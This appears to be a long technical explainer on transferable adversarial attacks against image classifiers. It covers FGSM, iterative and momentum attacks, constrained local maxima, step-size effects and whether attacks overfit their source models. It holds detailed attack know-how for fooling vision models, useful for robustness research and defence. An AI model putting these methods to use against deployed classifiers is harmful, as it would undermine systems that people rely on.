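# Local maxima, input transformations and loss curves in transferable adversarial attacks

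## Gradient attacks, source models and target models

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attack transfers if the altered picture also fools a classifier that was not used to make it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such pictures for every network they studied. A relatively large fraction of the pictures also fooled networks trained from scratch with a different number of layers or different starting weights, or on a separate set of images. They concluded that adversarial examples were not just a result of overfitting to one model. Within a few years, however, overfitting to one model had become the usual explanation for attacks that fail to transfer.

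### The loss that an attack raises

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each class it can name. These raw outputs are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. The cross-entropy loss of an image $x$ whose true class is $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class:

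$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The loss is near zero when the true class has almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-class example in which logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2 produce probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. If the first class is the true one, the loss is about 0.45. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the true class, which gives −0.36, 0.29 and 0.07. The loss therefore rises if the first logit falls or either of the others grows, and the second logit affects it more than the third because its class has a higher probability. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

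A higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. For the label to be wrong, some other class must have at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). But when there are many classes, a loss above 0.69 does not guarantee a wrong label. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most transfer experiments use, has 1,000 classes, and a model can label an image correctly at a loss of 2 if the remaining probability is spread thinly among the other classes. An error is certain only when the loss is above 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. An attack can also keep raising the loss after the label is already wrong.

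### One step or many

The altered image has to stay close to the original. The usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. (In a colour image each pixel has three values, one per channel, and the rule applies to each.) An adversarial example is then a solution, or in practice an approximate solution, of a constrained problem:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

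The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) limited most of their experiments to budgets of at most 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use 16 in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

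For a deep network the loss is a very irregular function of the image, and nobody can solve the problem exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its linear approximation at the original image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the change to the image, the linear approximation predicts a rise of $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$. Each term of that sum is largest when its pixel value moves the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

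$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The same argument explains why such small changes can have a large effect on the output. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the change shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays at $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label an ImageNet classifier, GoogLeNet, gave to a photograph by altering each input by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

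FGSM computes one gradient and trusts it over the whole distance. Kurakin and colleagues proposed taking many small steps instead, with a fresh gradient at each, and called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Most of the transfer literature calls the same attack I-FGSM. It is the plain attack, the baseline for everything that adds momentum or transformations:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

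Here α is the step size. The clipping operation pulls each pixel value back if it has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255.

In this example, three pixels have original values of 100, 50 and 254, the budget is 4 and the step size is 2. The first step raises the first two pixels and lowers the third. The second step lowers the first pixel and raises the other two, so the values are now 100, 54 and 254. The third update goes as follows.

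| Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.30 | 98 | 96 to 104 | 98 |
| 50 | 54 | +0.02 | 56 | 46 to 54 | 54 |
| 254 | 254 | +0.90 | 256 | 250 to 255 | 255 |

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so before clipping, a gradient of 0.02 moves its pixel as far as one of 0.90. The pixel that began at 50 has already changed by its full budget, so it stays where it is even though its gradient is not zero. FGSM, using only the gradient signs of the first step, would have produced 104, 54 and 250, with every pixel at the edge of its budget. The iterative attack's net changes are −2, +4 and +1. Typically, a single step changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack reverses some of its earlier movement whenever a gradient changes sign.

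The effect of a reversal in gradient sign depends on the step size and the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and, at a budget of 16, 20 steps, so a pixel could take two steps in the opposite direction and still reach the limit. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) sets the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, and Wang and colleagues do the same with T = 10. With ten steps of that size, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and one step in the opposite direction leaves it at 80% of the budget.

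Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the same update projected gradient descent (PGD) and the clipping "projection". (The descent is on the negative of the loss, so the loss goes up.) They start the attack at a random point inside the budget and restart it many times to see where different runs end. The manual of the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes BIM as PGD without the random start.

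### Source models and target models

Every formula above uses the gradient of a model's loss, so the attacker needs access to that model's weights. This model is the source model, which many papers call the surrogate or white-box model. The attacker then tests the finished image on a different model, called the target, victim or black-box model, without using its gradients. The source success rate is the share of adversarial images that the source model misclassifies, and the transfer rate is the share that the target model misclassifies.

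The distinction matters to anyone who runs a classifier and keeps its weights private. An attacker can train a substitute, compute the attack on it and send the resulting images to the real system. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gave this scenario as the reason for studying transfer. The defender has to know whether an attack computed on one model threatens another, and can't find out by testing only their own model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack computed on the network itself, and more than 64% under transferred attacks.

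Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, write the attacker's aim as two inequalities: the adversarial image should have a higher loss than the original on the source model, and also on a model whose weights the attacker does not know. The attacker can work directly only on the source model's loss. Whoever runs the experiment can record three different losses after each step $t$:

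- the source loss, which is the source model's loss on the adversarial image $x_t$ as it stands;
- the transformed loss, which is the source model's loss on a randomly altered copy of $x_t$, for instance a resized one, either for a single random draw or averaged over many;
- the target loss, which is the target model's loss on $x_t$.

Each of these losses gives a loss curve when plotted against the number of steps. The plain attack climbs the source loss. An attack that computes its gradients on transformed copies climbs the transformed loss, and the function it climbs changes slightly at each step because it makes a new random draw. A transfer attack cannot climb the target loss directly, because that would take the target's gradients, but an experimenter who has both models can measure it. The curves that Mądry and colleagues published, from 20 runs of PGD on each of several images, show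 the source loss. They rise fairly consistently and level off after a small number of steps. They don't measure transfer, because the calculation involves no second model.

### The puzzle and the usual explanation

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found that iterative attacks fooled the source model more often than FGSM did. Counterintuitively, their images transferred less often to similar models, at least when counting only images that had already fooled the source. The experiment used four closely related ImageNet classifiers of the Inception family, two of which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Kurakin and colleagues recommended one-step attacks for use against unseen models, and treated the poor transfer of iterative attacks as a kind of indirect protection. They suggested that iterative attacks might transfer poorly because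 they tend to overfit to the parameters of a specific network, but said they had not studied this further.

Dong and colleagues developed that remark into an explanation. On their account, FGSM underfits the source model because the linear approximation is inaccurate over a large distance. I-FGSM moves greedily uphill and "can easily drop into poor local maxima", meaning images from which no small permitted change raises the loss. Two networks trained on the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries (the borders between the regions of images that get different labels), and each may have odd pockets near a given image that the other lacks. The iterative attack ends up in one of these pockets. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues used momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one and keeps the direction of movement steadier. Xie and colleagues accepted the explanation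 but proposed resizing and padding the image at random before computing the gradient. They based their argument on data augmentation, the practice of training a network on randomly altered copies of its images so that it does not overfit.

The explanation is still in circulation. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) blames a local optimum for the poor results of long attacks on models that combine sound and video. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) presents input transformations as a response to overfitting. Taken apart, the explanation consists of five premises:

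1. The plain attack stops at a local maximum of the source loss.
2. That maximum is peculiar to the source model.
3. Further steps therefore harm transfer.
4. Random transformations remove such maxima or steer the attack around them.
5. The loss curve shows this happening, with a plateau where the attack gets stuck and a continued rise where it escapes.

Stopping at a local maximum and overfitting to the source model can occur separately. An attack could stop at a maximum that the target model shares, which would not harm transfer. It could also overfit without stopping, if the source loss kept rising while the target loss fell. Calling the maxima "poor" partly obscures this distinction. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled its source model almost every time, so the maxima were high enough to cause errors there. They can only have been poor for other models. That is a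 claim about how two models differ, and the source loss alone is no evidence for it.

The claim that more steps reduce transfer is based on an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who raised the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10 and saw the transfer rate of I-FGSM gradually fall. But they set the step size to ε/T, so it shrank as they added steps, and the attack with T = 1 is just FGSM. Zhang and colleagues held the step size fixed and found that adding steps improved transfer. Dong and colleagues also mention that momentum might help simply because steadier directions produce a larger total change to the image.

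The main evidence for transformations is that they often raise the transfer rate, but they could do this in a way that has nothing to do with local maxima. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) also reports that the benefit breaks down when the source model has been trained to resist attacks.

The plots that Dong and colleagues use to support their account show success rates and the similarity of successive updates, not any of the three losses. The source loss would plateau if the attack had reached a local maximum, but it would plateau in much the same way if the attack's fixed-size steps were jumping back and forth across a ridge.

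## What it means for an iterative attack to stall

A local maximum under a perturbation budget has an exact definition, so anyone with access to the source model can check whether an attack stopped at one. If no pixel has reached the budget limit, the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a local maximum. But an adversarial image reaches the limit at many pixels, and the gradient there can be large even though no small permitted change raises the loss.

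### The condition for a constrained local maximum

Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the lowest and highest values that pixel value $x_i$ may take, given both the budget and the 0–255 range, and let $g_i$ be the derivative of the source loss with respect to $x_i$. The image can be a local maximum only if one of these holds for every $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
l_i < x_i < u_i \ &\text{ and } \ g_i = 0 \\
x_i = u_i \ &\text{ and } \ g_i \ge 0 \\
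x_i = l_i \ &\text{ and } \ g_i \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

At a local maximum, each pixel value either has a zero gradient or is at its limit with the gradient pointing outward. Otherwise, a small permitted step along the gradient would raise the loss. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) states the same rule in terms of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for optimality under constraints.

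Meeting the rule does not guarantee a maximum, since a local minimum inside the box also has a zero gradient. An image is a local maximum if every pixel value is at its limit with a nonzero gradient pointing outward. If some pixel values are inside their range, the loss must also curve downward in those directions.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned the rule into a single number. Write $r_i$ for the distance that pixel value $i$ could still move in the direction of its own gradient. The number is

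$$c(x) = \sum_i |g_i|\, r_i$$

The quantity $c$ is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation predicts, and it is zero exactly when every pixel value meets the condition. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the gradients just before the third update were −0.30, +0.02 and +0.90. The first pixel could still fall by 4, the second could not rise any further, and the third could rise by 1 before reaching 255, so $c$ was 1.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 2.1.

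The experiment behind this measure used a small CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. On 20 randomly chosen images, the measure fell steadily towards zero over ten steps of PGD, while the source loss rose and levelled off at widely differing heights. The height of a plateau is therefore a poor guide to whether the run has reached a stationary point. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) also gives the premise some theoretical support. It proves that on a very wide network, with a small budget and small steps, projected gradient descent very probably ends close to a local maximum on the edge of the allowed region. The proof assumes a budget on the Euclidean length of the change and steps along the actual gradient rather than its sign, and the number of steps it needs grows with the inverse square of the step size.

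A transfer attack usually takes ten large sign steps on an ordinary network, and neither result covers that case. Its loss curve can flatten or end before the attack reaches a local maximum. The steps may be too large for the loss surface, the run may be too short, the loss function may be nearly flat in that range, or the computed gradient may be zero or useless.

### Steps that jump across a ridge

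Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to two pixels, each limited to 4 in either direction, and let the source loss be

$$J = 10 + a + b - 5\,|a - b|$$

The surface has a ridge along $a = b$ that rises to a loss of 18 at $a = b = 4$. Suppose the step size is 1 and the attack has reached $a = 1$, $b = 0$, where the loss is 6. The gradient is (−4, +6), so the sign step lowers $a$ and raises $b$, giving $a = 0$, $b = 1$. The loss there is also 6, but the gradient is (+6, −4), so the next step returns to $a = 1$, $b = 0$. The attack alternates between these two images forever, although neither is a local maximum.

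Smaller steps would bring the attack closer to the ridge. But each step would still lower one pixel by as much as it raises the other, so the attack makes no progress along the ridge unless it lands exactly on it. The raw gradient avoids this problem because it raises $b$ by more than it lowers $a$. The example depends on the sharp crease at $a = b$, but networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, have creases too.

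On a smooth loss, shrinking the step does help. If $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes from one image to another, a sign step that moves all $d$ pixel values raises the loss by at least

$$\alpha \sum_i |g_i| - \frac{L \alpha^2 d}{2}$$

The step always raises the loss when the average gradient size per pixel value is above $L\alpha/2$. Below that level the step may overshoot, and with a fixed $\alpha$ the loss can hover around the same value for the rest of the run.

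Both problems are well known in optimisation. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that sign steps fail to converge even on several simple convex problems, which have no inferior local optima to get stuck in. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that in real attacks, PGD with a fixed step size often fell into a cycle of two images on the boundary of the allowed region, and sometimes into longer cycles. The paper proposes detecting the cycle and stopping, since an attack with no random element repeats itself endlessly once it returns to an earlier image. It found no cycles in the interior, and suggests this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its boundary.

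### Runs that end too soon

With the usual setting α = ε/T, a pixel whose update reverses direction even once ends the run short of its limit. If the gradient at that pixel is still nonzero, the image is not a local maximum, and the loss may still be rising when the run ends.

The setting also makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* points out, the step size depends on the planned number of steps, so a twenty-step run follows a different path from the beginning and can't be treated as a continuation of a ten-step run.

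*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) proves a small result for a one-pixel image that shows why extra steps are useful. Suppose the steps add up to more than the budget. If they all point the same way, the pixel must end at its limit with the gradient pointing outward, so $c$ is zero. A nonzero $c$ therefore means that some steps pointed in different directions. Until the steps add up to the budget, a nonzero $c$ doesn't show this, because the pixel may not have had time to reach its limit.

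An attack that starts at a random point inside the budget needs even more steps, because the farthest limit may be 2ε away. Mądry and colleagues attacked networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale and 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the two limits are 0.6 apart. Their robust MNIST network labelled 93.2% of images correctly after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100 steps of the same size. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from pixels that 40 steps could not move far enough. Adding steps while keeping the step size fixed tests whether a run is too short.

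### A loss that is nearly flat at the start

With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the true class's lead $m$, which is its logit minus the other class's logit:

$$J = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The slope below is the size of the derivative of this loss with respect to $m$.

| Lead of the true class, $m$ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
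| −5 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 10 | 1.0 |

An untargeted attack, which only has to make the label wrong, starts near the top of the table, where its gradient is weakest. Cutting the lead from 10 to 5 brings the image halfway to a change of label but adds less than 0.007 to the loss, while cutting it from −5 to −10 adds 5. If the lead fell by the same amount at every step, the loss curve would start almost flat, bend upward around the change of label and then rise in a nearly straight line. A flat stretch at the start is therefore not evidence of a local maximum. A plateau at a high source loss must have another cause, because the slope there is close to 1 and the loss has no upper limit.

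A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label by lowering the loss for that label. Its gradient is weakest when the attack is close to succeeding, which matters in long runs.

The plain attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so saturation flattens the loss curve without slowing the attack, unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits. In the two-class case, once the lead reaches about 17, the true class's probability is so close to 1 that a direct calculation rounds it to exactly 1. The computed derivative for the true class's logit is then zero. The derivative for the other logit is about 0.00000004 at that point and doesn't round to zero until the lead is around 100. When both derivatives are zero, the sign of the gradient is also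 zero, and the attack stops moving at an image that may be far from a maximum.

Attacks stalled in this way against defensive distillation, an early defense. A distilled network divides its logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not afterwards, so the logits grow by that factor. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), this made the probabilities so extreme that the gradients rounded to zero, and existing attacks stalled even though adversarial examples existed. Restoring the division made the gradients nonzero again.

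Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same kind of check on a defended CIFAR-10 network. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions. Without the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Rescaling the logits made the attack much stronger. In their main evaluation, the network still labelled 79.67% of images correctly after an attack on cross-entropy, but 40.22% after a combination of four different attacks.

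Rounding error can make the gradient inaccurate before it vanishes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that while the model still labels the input correctly, the useful part of the gradient, which pushes the runner-up class past the true one, includes a factor of one minus the true class's probability. The worst-case rounding error stays the same size, so the relative error grows as this factor shrinks. Some of the gradient's signs may then be wrong, and the sign function gives wrong signs as much weight as right ones. Yu and colleagues keep the relative error small by rescaling the logits according to the true class's lead over the runner-up.

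Gradients can also be accurate but unhelpful. Croce and Hein tested a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. It still labelled 39.99% of images correctly after their cross-entropy attack, but 20.44% after Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. With more attempts, Square Attack cut the figure to 8.0% on 500 images. A search without gradients is a useful check in such cases, because if it finds a higher loss near the point where the gradient attack stopped, that point was not a local maximum.

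### What random restarts found

Mądry and colleagues carried out the largest direct search for local maxima of the source loss. For five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget and continued each run until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks. In every case the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

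The end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line from one end point to another, the loss fell by a constant factor in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues concluded that there are many separate maxima of similar height.

The dip is the best evidence that the end points are separate. The distance between them is harder to interpret. If each of $d$ pixel values can change by at most ε, two random points in the resulting box are about 0.82ε√d apart, and two random corners are about 1.41ε√d apart. If the end points were as far apart as random points and the perturbations leading to them were at right angles, the typical change to a pixel value was about 58% of the budget ε. In that case, many pixel values ended strictly inside their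 allowed range, and at a true maximum the gradient of the loss with respect to those values must be zero.

Some of those gradients may have been zero. The first layer of the robust MNIST network applies a threshold to the image, so small changes to dark enough pixels have no effect. Such a pixel keeps its random starting value, so two runs can end far apart while differing only in ways that don't affect the network. Other pixels may still have been jumping back and forth. Mądry and colleagues took a levelled-off loss as the sign of a maximum and did not report the gradients at the end points.

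If different maxima have nearly the same source loss, it is unclear what makes one of them "poor". The word usually suggests a low peak with a higher one nearby, but the restarts give little evidence of such peaks. The starting point does matter for some images. On the robust MNIST network, taking the best of 20 restarts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% at 40 steps. Even a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. But such images are rare on ordinary source models and can't explain poor transfer.

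The restarts do not rule out that some maxima work well on the source model but poorly on others. One could test this by running many end points for the same image through a second model and checking whether the target loss varies much more than the source loss. If it does, the concentration of source losses would hurt the attacker, who could not use the source loss to pick out the maxima that transfer.

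The restarts don't prove that no higher maxima exist, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact search for the smallest change that would fool a given network. When that change was barely within the budget, PGD with a single random start often missed it. All 100,000 restarts for an image also used the same kind of step, so they could have fallen short for the same reason.

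### Plateaus under a fixed step size

Croce and Hein found evidence of this shared shortfall on some of the same networks. They attacked two robust networks for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, including those of Mądry and colleagues, with 1,000 steps of PGD. They tried seven fixed step sizes, from twice the budget down to a hundredth of it, with and without momentum. The loss levelled off after a few steps except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs did not end with better results. Croce and Hein plotted the best loss found so far, averaged over 1,000 images. This curve can never fall, so it looks level even if an attack is jumping back and forth across a ridge.

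Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not cut then. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

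On all four networks, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any fixed step size. If the loss rises again after the attack returns to its best image and takes smaller steps, that image was not a local maximum. The step size therefore caused many of the plateaus. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because the PGD it was compared with used momentum too.

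The practical difference was small. In a wider comparison of 43 networks, nearly all with some defence against attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average of 54.84% of images correctly labelled when maximising cross-entropy, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Fixed steps kept the attack from reaching a maximum of the loss, but usually didn't keep it from getting close enough to change the label. None of these figures measure transfer, and most transfer experiments use ordinary networks without such defences as sources.

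### Sign reversals and unspent budget

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) measured how much five popular attacks changed pixel values in the setting that transfer experiments use, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The average change at the end of the run was between 10 and 11, which left about a third of the budget unused.

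An attack might stall because many pixels stop changing early, or because they keep changing but undo their own progress. To find out which, the researchers tracked two attacks step by step on an Inception network: the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, and Admix, which mixes other photographs into the image before computing the gradient. More than 95% of pixels changed at every step, up to the last. By the end, more than half of the pixels were reversing direction from one step to the next.

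An average change of 10 to 11 amounts to six or seven net steps out of ten, so the typical pixel took fewer than two steps in the wrong direction. Random signs would have produced an average change of only about 4. With so few wrong steps, most of the reversals must have come late in the run, after a fairly consistent start.

These images do not obviously satisfy the condition for a local maximum, since most of their pixel values had room to change and nearly all of them were still changing. Zhu and colleagues infer that a pixel that keeps reversing is probably close to its best value and stepping over it, which would put the image near a maximum but not at one. But the two-pixel ridge shows that constant reversals can also happen far below the maximum, and counting signs cannot distinguish the two cases. The stationarity measure $c$ could help, but Zhu and colleagues did not report it. All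 five attacks use momentum, which damps reversals, so the plain attack probably reverses at least as often.

Zhu and colleagues responded by multiplying a pixel's step size by 0.94 each time its direction reversed. They also averaged gradients from images near the current one. To isolate the effect of the shrinking steps, they varied the factor from 0.5 to 1, at which the steps never shrink. The average success rate was highest near 0.94, but it varied by only a few percentage points over the whole range.

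*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports a similar benefit. It found that the success rate of sign-based attacks sometimes dropped sharply as the number of steps grew, and it identifies step sizes that never shrink as one cause. Attacks whose step sizes can only decrease were more stable and transferred better. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that settling into a maximum of the source loss ruins transfer. Smaller steps let an attack settle more precisely, so under that explanation they should have made transfer worse.

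## Does the attack overfit its source model?

Here, an attack overfits its source model if further steps raise the source loss while the target loss levels off or falls. The best-known experiments on this question report the source success rate and the transfer rate instead of recording both losses. The source success rate is a poor substitute for the source loss because it often reaches 100% within a few steps, while the loss can keep rising. The main evidence for overfitting is therefore that transfer rates fall as attacks take more steps, but transfer rates can also fall because the attack has changed the image less.

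### An image trained on one model

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a network:

| Training a network | Making an adversarial image |
|---|---|
| Weights | Pixel values |
| Training examples | Source model or models |
| Falling training loss | Rising source loss |
| Unseen test examples | Target models |
| Generalisation | Transfer |

The comparison suggests some remedies. A network generalises better if it trains on more examples, so an image should transfer better if the attacker crafts it on several source models at once. Dong and colleagues also expected momentum to help, because they believe it helps networks generalise in training.

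The analogy is loose in several places. Attacking one source model corresponds to training on a single example, and a network trained that way would be useless on any other example. Yet images made on one model often fool others, presumably because the models have learned the same task from much the same photographs and so have far more in common than two training examples do.

Guarantees about generalisation usually assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* that source and target models often break this assumption. Their example is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, used to attack a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and is trained differently. Their bound on the attacker's error on target models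 therefore includes an extra term for the difference between source and target. Because of that difference, the target loss can rise at every step but more slowly than the source loss, which leaves the attack with a low transfer rate that more steps would improve.

Extra passes over the data usually let a network's weights move further from their starting values. In most transfer experiments, extra attack steps don't let a pixel move further, because the step size is ε/T, where T is the number of steps, and the pixel therefore travels a total distance of at most ε. Every reversal in direction brings the pixel back towards its original value, so an image made in ten steps has usually moved less than one made in a single step, even though it has had more optimisation.

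### Holes and momentum

The idea that a model has its own pockets of wrong labels comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which mapped the labels that several ImageNet networks give to images around a photograph. VGG-16's region of correct labels contained a small pocket where the label was wrong. The other networks had no such pocket, so an adversarial image inside it would fool only VGG-16. Dong and colleagues took such pockets to be the poor local maxima that trap iterative attacks.

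The map shows that such holes exist, but not that attacks end up in them. It covers only two dimensions, while the usual input for VGG-16, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528. A hole is also defined by its labels, so it need not contain a local maximum, and the loss may keep rising across it.

Other experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how far the image moves from the original. They ran the optimiser Adam on the source model's loss with no limit on the size of the change. With a small learning rate, the root mean square change per pixel value was less than 2 on the 0–255 scale, and the images fooled the source model but transferred poorly. With a learning rate of 4, the change grew to about 23 and most images transferred. A small hole near the original could trap a weak perturbation, but an attack with a budget of 16 may well be able to move out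 of it.

Dong and colleagues proposed to avoid the holes with an attack called MI-FGSM, which replaces the current gradient with a running total $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v_{t+1})$$

The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps a step with a large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far.

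Suppose the normalised gradients at one pixel over five steps are +3, +2, −1, −2 and +1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice, down twice and up once, for a net change of one step up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4, 2 and 3, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up five times. Momentum makes the direction steadier but also moves the pixel five times as far.

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models label correctly, with a budget of 16, ten steps of 1.6 and μ = 1. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that each model mislabels when the source is Inception-v3.

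| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM did much better than FGSM on the source model and worse on every target. The pattern was less uniform with other sources. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve source-target pairings among these four networks. I-FGSM was 3 to 5 percentage points ahead in the other two, where the target was Inception-v3 and the source was Inception-v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2. MI-FGSM had the highest transfer rate in all twelve.

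"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" compared I-FGSM and MI-FGSM using 1 to 10 steps. As the number of steps rose, the transfer rate of I-FGSM gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. Across values of μ from 0 to 2, transfer peaked near μ = 1. Momentum also raised the cosine similarity of successive updates, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The paper concluded that I-FGSM overfits, and that steadier updates help an attack escape from regions peculiar to the source model. But it did not check whether I-FGSM images lay in such regions, or whether MI-FGSM images lay outside them.

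### Gradients computed near the original image

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, saw a similar decline but emphasized a different cause. They attacked a ResNet-18 with one to five steps of size ε/T and tested the images on five other networks, two of them transformers. With two or more steps, I-FGSM fooled the source model every time, but with four or more, its images transferred worse than those of FGSM.

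Their explanation is that gradients computed near the original photograph point in directions that work on many models, while gradients computed further away do not. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to respond to similar features. A heavily altered image is unlike the training data, so different networks may respond to different features in it. On this account, transfer depends on where the attack computes its gradients. FGSM moves the image furthest of all, but it computes its only gradient at the original.

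To test the idea, they shrank the steps during the run, which gives the early gradients a larger share of the budget. They tried logarithmic, linear, quadratic and exponential schedules. The average transfer rate rose by 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points but stayed below that of FGSM.

The gain fits their explanation, but shrinking steps can also make the total change larger. Under the exponential schedule, each step is about 2.7 times smaller than the last, so the first step uses about 63% of the budget, or about 10 when the budget is 16. Even if every later step went the other way, the pixel would still end about 4 from its original value, whereas with ten equal steps it could end where it began.

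The final method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues uses two copies of the image. The attack moves the first copy in small steps early and larger ones later, so it stays near the original for longer. It averages all the gradients computed on the first copy so far and moves the second copy, which becomes the adversarial image, according to the sign of that average. This raised I-FGSM's average success rate by 19.4 percentage points, to 92.5%. Averaging makes reversals rarer, as momentum does, so this gain could also come partly from a larger total change.

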